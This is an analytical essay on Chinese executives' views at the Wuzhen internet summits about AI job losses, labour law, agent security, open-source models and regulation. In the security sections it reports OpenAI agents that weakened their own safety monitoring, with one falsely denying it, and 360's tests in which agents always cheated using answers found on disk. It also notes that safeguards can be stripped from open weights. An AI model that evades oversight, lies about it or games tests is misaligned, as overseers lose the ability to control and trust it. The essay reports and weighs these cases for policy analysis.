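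"Bury" is a little strong. Stephen G. points out in *China on AI Job Loss* that *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's training school for senior officials, discussed legislation to manage AI job losses that same month. Officials could discuss the subject, but it was still unusual for a celebrated company to raise it so starkly in Wuzhen. Chen's bluntness is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he is right. His prediction that AI will do everyone's job also flatters what his company is building.

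In 2026 the Tencent executive Xi Dan said that the core of developing AI is to enlarge people's value and role, and that technology companies should hold to "people first, AI for good" even though AI may reshape work and daily life (Xinhua). This is an aim, and it is compatible with Chen's forecast. If AI doubled what each designer could produce, it would enlarge the designer's role, but if demand for designs stayed the same, only half as many designers would be needed.

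Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba's Qwen team said on the 2026 panel that employers used to judge people by expertise, execution, experience and hours, but that how well someone directs AI tools now matters more. He expected three abilities to become more valuable: asking better questions, organising AI, and picking out and judging the information that matters. He also thought AI would reduce inequality in education, because a child in a remote area could access top-level expertise cheaply. His wife had made a black-hole simulation for their child, who loves astronomy, by giving a model a few sentences of instructions.

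Liu compared AI to an industrial revolution that would give people more time for their dreams and for each other, a comparison Chen rejected. Liu's advice about skills is sensible for now, but the skills he listed are largely those of a manager, and a team needs few managers. Future models may also get better at organising other models and judging the results. Liu came closer than most to giving the public warning Chen wanted, though he didn't name an occupation that people should avoid.

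### Jobs and policy in China

Chinese unemployment figures do not yet show who is right. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who are not in school reached 18.9% in August 2025, Stephen G. writes. An earlier series peaked at 21.3% in mid-2023, but the two numbers are not comparable because the statistics bureau then suspended the series and changed its method. The 2023 peak came too early for large models to have caused much of it, and a housing slump and weak manufacturing are an obvious alternative explanation for both figures. Wu Hong, an adviser at the Communication University of China, told Stephen G. that broad economic pressure was hurting employment more than any single technology.

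The government wants both fast AI adoption and stable employment. Its AI plan targets more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and promotes "human–machine coordination". In a December 2025 case, Beijing's labour authority stated that replacing a worker with AI is not a legal ground for dismissal. The employer had argued that AI was a "material change" in circumstances. The arbitrator replied that such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The worker was awarded 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). In January 2026 the labour ministry said it would issue documents on AI's effect on employment.

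The ruling gives some protection to people who already have jobs but does little for those looking for one, since a company can wait for staff to leave, use short contracts or hire nobody new. Two proposals made at the national legislature's annual session in 2025 would go further. Liu Qingfeng, who heads the speech-technology company iFLYTEK, proposed a rule that would require firms that use a lot of AI to report data on the jobs it replaces, making the whistleblowing Chen called for compulsory. Lü Guoquan of the national trade union federation suggested borrowing foreign measures, including a limit of 30% on the share of workers a company may replace in any one position, far below the 90% workforce reduction at JD.com's sorting centre.

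Paying for large job losses would be hard. From 2016 to 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan for an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each. At that rate, ten million workers displaced by AI would cost 770 billion yuan. Local governments, which were expected to contribute similar sums for the miners, are now deep in debt.

### Creativity and control in 2026

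Recent evidence counts against Ma's claim about creativity. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. Inventing a construction that experts had missed is creative by any ordinary standard, even though people posed the problem and mathematics is only one part of creativity. Workers therefore can't count on humans remaining the only source of new ideas.

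The record on control is more mixed. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company found out, so these cases fall well short of the dangers Chen had in mind. But they count against Ma's reasoning, because the agents got around human controls without needing a soul.

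### When Chen's forecast can be judged

Chen's honeymoon stage should last until sometime between 2028 and 2030. If, before then, companies that adopt AI cut staff much faster than similar companies that don't, he was too optimistic about that stage. The second stage runs from about 2030 to 2035, and can be tested by comparing hiring, especially of young people, in occupations where AI does well with hiring in those where it does badly. Dismissals would be a poor guide because Chinese employers have legal reasons to avoid them.

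The last stage begins around 2035, and Chen's forecast runs until November 2045. He did not define "most jobs", which matters because machines could do most of the work that people did in 2025 while nearly everyone found other work. In that case, Ma would be right about employment. The two men differ over how many adults will still have paid work, for how many hours and at what pay. If all three are close to today's levels in 2045, Chen will have been wrong, even if few of today's occupations survive. Ma's 30 years end in 2047.

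## Security, open-source models and regulation

Chen Deli's warning about jobs ended with a call for technology companies to protect human safety, but he did not explain how. Other speakers in Wuzhen have been more specific. In 2023 they worried mostly about private data, and by 2026 they were discussing AI agents that exceed their instructions and open-source models that nobody can withdraw after release.

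### From leaked data to disobedient agents

At the 2023 summit Yang Yuanqing, the chairman and chief executive of the computer maker Lenovo, praised large models for speeding up the use of AI, but said that protecting privacy and data while raising productivity was still a challenge. Zhou Hongyi called for innovation in cybersecurity, public platforms that offer security services, and more products to protect personal information. Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023) reports both remarks. It also quotes the legal scholar Ji Weidong, who said that a large model in conversation can retrieve more personal information than a search engine. Users also volunteer more to a chatbot, such as a whole contract instead of a few search terms.

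Zhou had given more detail that June at the conference's Nishan Dialogue in Shandong. In *Building secure, trusted AI*, Ma (2023) reported that Zhou worried about data security, trustworthy content and cost, as well as weak industry knowledge, which he criticised again in 2024. Zhou wanted specialised models that were "controllable", by which he seems to have meant little more than that a company could rely on them as assistants.

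In November 2025 Hu Zhenquan, president of 360's digital security group, brought a white paper on the security of large models to Wuzhen. He named data leaks and malicious misuse of data as new risks. *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application* (Fan, 2025) reports that 360 recommended both protection around a model and security built into the platform that runs it. The advice is sound because an external filter is useless once an attacker gets past it, though 360 also sells both kinds of protection to governments, banks and factories.

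A year later, at the 2026 summit, 360's president, Ye Jian, added that a faulty model used to "say the wrong thing", whereas a faulty agent may "do the wrong thing". Companies therefore have to limit the tools an agent can use and the tasks it can carry out. Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026) reported that he then presented a 360 product that records what agents do and can halt dangerous operations. Its name, 紧箍宙, is a pun on the spell that controls the Monkey King in *Journey to the West*.

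Zhou has gone much further outside Wuzhen. In *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), an interview with the technology site TMTPost, he said in October that loss of control was certain. He based this partly on what AI can now do, saying that agents can operate production lines and that models such as Anthropic's Mythos find software flaws faster and more cheaply than people. Attackers can pass a hacker's experience on to agents and then copy the agents. He said a perfect human hacker is rare, but someone could run a thousand fairly good artificial ones without rest. He expects the danger to grow as AI systems learn to improve themselves.

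Zhou also explained why an agent would do damage that its owner never wanted. Developers train models by rewarding them for reaching a goal, and he thinks this leaves all models inclined to reach it by any means. He said a strong enough goal overrides the moral training, and that this doesn't require the machine to be conscious. In 360's own tests, agents that found the answers in another folder on the disk always used them to cheat.

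Zhou's claim that loss of control is "certain" is less alarming than it sounds, because he counts small failures, which he compared to losing a pet mouse rather than a tiger. With enough agents at work, some will surely break a rule, so the claim is close to trivial for small failures. He said that very serious results were unlikely today.

His account of motive is stronger. The cheating agent supports it, as do the OpenAI agents that weakened their company's monitoring while following routine instructions. But he said that "all models have this tendency" without saying how often they act on it. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut once in ten tasks requires different precautions from one that does so once in a million.

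Zhou proposes countering AI threats with AI. He had promoted the idea in September at a public-security forum in Lianyungang. According to company publicity carried by Caijing (2026), he said there that 360's flaw-finding system had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since June. In November, Ye put the total at over 15,000. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws were serious or how many have been fixed.

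The claim that only AI can guard AI is the weakest step in the argument, and 360 profits if customers believe it. If strong goals make agents break rules, AI guards could break them too, because they also have goals. Withholding the password to a production database works regardless of how any AI behaves. The objection does not apply to Ye's advice on permissions, records and a way to stop the agent, which a company can follow without buying anything from 360.

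### Why give the models away?

Zhou still supported open source, which he said was "absolutely certain to win". The mood in Wuzhen in 2026 also favored it, and the official theme was openness. Joe Tsai of Alibaba told the opening ceremony that AI can become universal only through open source, and that only universal use can make it sustainable and inclusive. According to Yicai, he described this as a point of consensus in a debate with many views. Chinese developers may agree on it, but the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

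Tsai cited Alibaba's own record as evidence. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026) reports more than 470 open Qwen models, over 4 billion downloads and more than 330,000 derivative models. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because one developer can download the same model many times. The number of derivatives is more informative because somebody had to adapt each one. It is over four times the 78,000 that Alibaba counted in 2024.

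The best example in Xinhua's report is a non-profit in Uganda that used Qwen to build a language model covering 68 African languages. A large company has little commercial reason to serve a language with few speakers, and a small charity could not afford to train such a model from scratch. Tsai was right that developers in poorer countries no longer have to do so.

His "only" is still too strong, because a closed model can reach a billion people if it is cheap and convenient. WeChat is closed software, and nearly everyone in China uses it. Open source matters most where closed models don't work, as for neglected languages, places with no network, and organisations that can't let their data leave their premises.

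Gao Xi of DeepSeek gave a different reason for openness on the panel that afternoon, saying it will bring AGI sooner. He said a company that solves a problem should publish the answer so that others can test it and build on it, because blocking a competitor also delays AGI. Zhejiang Online's *数智新侠影* (2026) reports his example of a cancer treatment that might arrive with AGI, in which case each year of delay would mean more deaths. DeepSeek had already acted on this view on 20 October, when it released DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for large numbers of users, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

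Tsai said that Chinese companies had converged on open source because they look "beyond self-interest". Gao more frankly called it a selfless act done from selfish motives, and asked whether human society had not always worked that way, as 光明网 reported. He meant that whoever shares research also benefits when others improve it. Gao's explanation is more believable, partly because it flatters his own company less. It also fits the business models that 龚进辉 (2026) describes in *世界互联网大会聚焦开源AI，封闭大模型时代正在翻篇？*. Some Chinese companies open a basic model to attract developers, keep more advanced abilities closed and charge for private installations.

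An earlier AGI also leaves less time to make it safe, which weakens Gao's argument. He said on the same panel that DeepSeek was still researching how to control the risks of open models. If AGI arrives a year sooner, the lives saved by earlier cures have to be weighed against the earlier danger. Openness could plausibly speed up safety research too, but Gao would have to show that it speeds up safety research at least as much as everything else.

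### What happens after release

Wang Jian, who chaired the panel, asked what happens to privacy and security once many more people have a model. Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba's Qwen team answered most directly, saying that open models have additional safety problems. Nobody can recall a released model, so its developer can't fix a fault for everyone as it could with a closed one. An open model also lacks the outer layer of protection that a closed model gets from running on its developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and cut off abusers. The open model's only safeguards come from training, and anyone who has the weights can find ways around them.

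Gao conceded less and put more stress on the risks that closed models share. 赵 (2026), in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*, reports that Gao's colleagues were responding to the added risks of openness by analysing models and limiting some abilities of the open ones. This is restriction by capability, applied inside the company. Liu's second concession applies here too, because a user who can retrain a model might restore what DeepSeek took out.

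Liu then called tiered access flawed. In the version 贾 describes, a regulator or developer would sort models into classes A, B and C, restrict access to the strongest, attach conditions to the middle class and leave the weakest open to all. Liu said people may be underestimating what current models can do, and that in a few years better training methods may unlock abilities in models that are already public. He concluded that tiers could not solve the root problem and that society should look outside the model, to laws and industry standards.

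His premise is reasonable, but it mostly supports more restriction. Suppose a dangerous ability begins at a score of 70 and a model scores 60 when its developer tests it. A simple tier system would let everyone download it. If later training can add 15 points, the model could then reach 75. To prevent this, the system would have to restrict models that score 55 or more. The more later training can add, the lower the threshold has to be. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because the developer can still release it the next year but can't withdraw it once it is out.

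Liu's conclusion would follow if nobody could estimate the hidden potential at all, since every model might then be dangerous and sorting them by today's scores would be arbitrary. But that is an argument for releasing far fewer models, unless the benefits justify the risk. Liu is also too pessimistic about testing. Before a release, a developer can retrain its own model as hard as it can for a dangerous task and measure how capable it becomes. This would not show what methods invented in 2030 could do, but it would catch some of what Liu fears.

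A better defence of his position is that by the time somebody unlocks a dangerous ability in an old Qwen model, newer models may be far ahead and defenders may be using them, so the old model would add little danger. Liu came close to this argument when he said that open models would get better at defence and that organisations could install them for protection. Zhejiang Daily's *三问AI开放共生* (2026) adds that he saw models improving at both attack and defence. Whether defenders stay ahead depends on how quickly they repair their systems, and a small hospital may take years to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon. The argument is also weaker for dangers such as toxins, which can't be patched like software.

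Liu could also argue that restriction would especially hurt the people open source helps most. He told the panel that students who come for job interviews say they did their experiments on Qwen's smaller models. But tiered access need not affect those models, because small models would usually be unrestricted.

Liu almost certainly made the argument against tiers, although Science and Technology Daily credits it to Gao. 贾 and Zhejiang Online both credit it to Liu. In Science and Technology Daily, a call for laws, industry standards and infrastructure immediately follows the argument, and 赵, 经济参考报 and Yicai Global all attribute that call to Liu. Science and Technology Daily probably merged the remarks of two consecutive speakers.

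### Replies from the others

Feng Wen of MiniMax said that openness gives users more control. A company or a country with private data can train an open model further and run it on its own machines, creating what Feng called "sovereign models". This answers Yang Yuanqing's 2023 concern well, because the data never has to leave those machines. Feng also expected users around the world to work out together how to install models safely. Her argument assumes careful users, however, and does not address Liu's concern about people who download a model to strip out its safeguards.

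John Higgins, the only panellist who does not work for a model developer, did not think open models were less safe, according to Xinhua. But he wanted "evidence-based trust" before they are used in hospitals, railways or cars. A friend of his who chairs a bank was very anxious about using open-source AI there because it was sometimes impossible to tell where a model came from. Higgins proposed shared tests and certification across borders, and admitted that developers might find these slow and frustrating.

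Certification would help the banker know what he is installing. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because criminals can use uncertified models. It would also have to cover modified models, because the model a hospital runs may differ considerably from the one that passed the test.

Wang Jian said that openness depends on models that people can trust, control and govern. Elsewhere at the summit, he suggested international norms for opening models, code and data in layers, and a joint response to safety risks, Science and Technology Daily reported. His layers separate the parts of a system, while Liu's A, B and C tiers separate strong models from weak ones. A developer could publish its weights and keep its data private, as many already do. That protects trade secrets and privacy better than it protects the public, since the weights are what an attacker needs.

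Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who chairs the conference's AI committee, told 光明网 that research, including his own team's, had shown that developers can make a model highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. If so, companies have lost their best excuse for releasing unsafe models. But a safeguard that doesn't weaken a model may also be easy to remove, so his finding helps closed models more than open ones. Zeng's practical proposals were more useful. He asked whether governments could warn companies of hazards promptly, and wanted countries to notify one another of serious incidents. Such warnings are especially valuable for open models, because the developer has no other way to reach everyone running a faulty copy.

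### What companies wanted from regulators

The executives' requests were modest and rather vague. Liu wanted better laws, industry standards and more safety infrastructure, but the reports of the panel mention no law that he thought was missing. Fang Rong, who chairs the telecoms company ZTE, said that the faster AI runs, the more it needs a "seat belt", and then described ZTE's internal safety process. Nii Quaynor, who chairs the internet company Ghana Dot Com, gave the clearest standard. He said that privacy and security sometimes require limits on openness, and that those limits must be justified, proportionate and transparent. A tier system with published thresholds could meet that test.

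China already regulates AI more than these requests might suggest. Its interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require companies whose public services could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. Hu Naying, of the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said at the 2026 summit that China supervises AI by category and grade and controls risk throughout a system's life. Science and Technology Daily noted that a national standards committee had updated its AI safety framework three times. That framework is non-binding guidance.

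So the companies already work under a graded system. Liu objected only to grading the models themselves and restricting access to the strongest. A regulator can still be stricter with a medical adviser than with a video game, even if the same model runs both.

The 2023 measures also don't address much of the problem Liu describes, because they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Someone abroad who downloads a Qwen model, removes its safeguards and uses it at home offers no such service. Laws against fraud and hacking may cover what that person does next, but only if the police can identify them. The laws Liu has in mind would need to work in many countries at once, which is harder than asking one developer to delay a release.

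The companies had little reason to fear that Beijing would ask them to wait. During the summit, an official of the Cyberspace Administration said that governments should encourage open source and sharing, according to 经济参考报. In his October interview, Zhou accused American companies of wanting stricter rules partly to shut out latecomers, as the nuclear powers did with non-proliferation. He may be partly right, but by the same reasoning, companies whose influence depends on free models benefit when regulation starts only after release.

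Published accounts of the panel do not mention any ability that would make Alibaba, DeepSeek or MiniMax withhold a model. Gao said that DeepSeek limits some abilities but did not identify them. The developers also did not address a problem that, according to Zhejiang Online, Higgins had raised. When an airliner crashes, a mature system assigns responsibility, but many people build an open model, and it may be hard to hold any one of them liable. If a hospital installs a version of Qwen that a third company has retrained, and it harms a patient, the blame could fall on Alibaba, the company that retrained it or the hospital, and each would have good arguments for blaming the other two.
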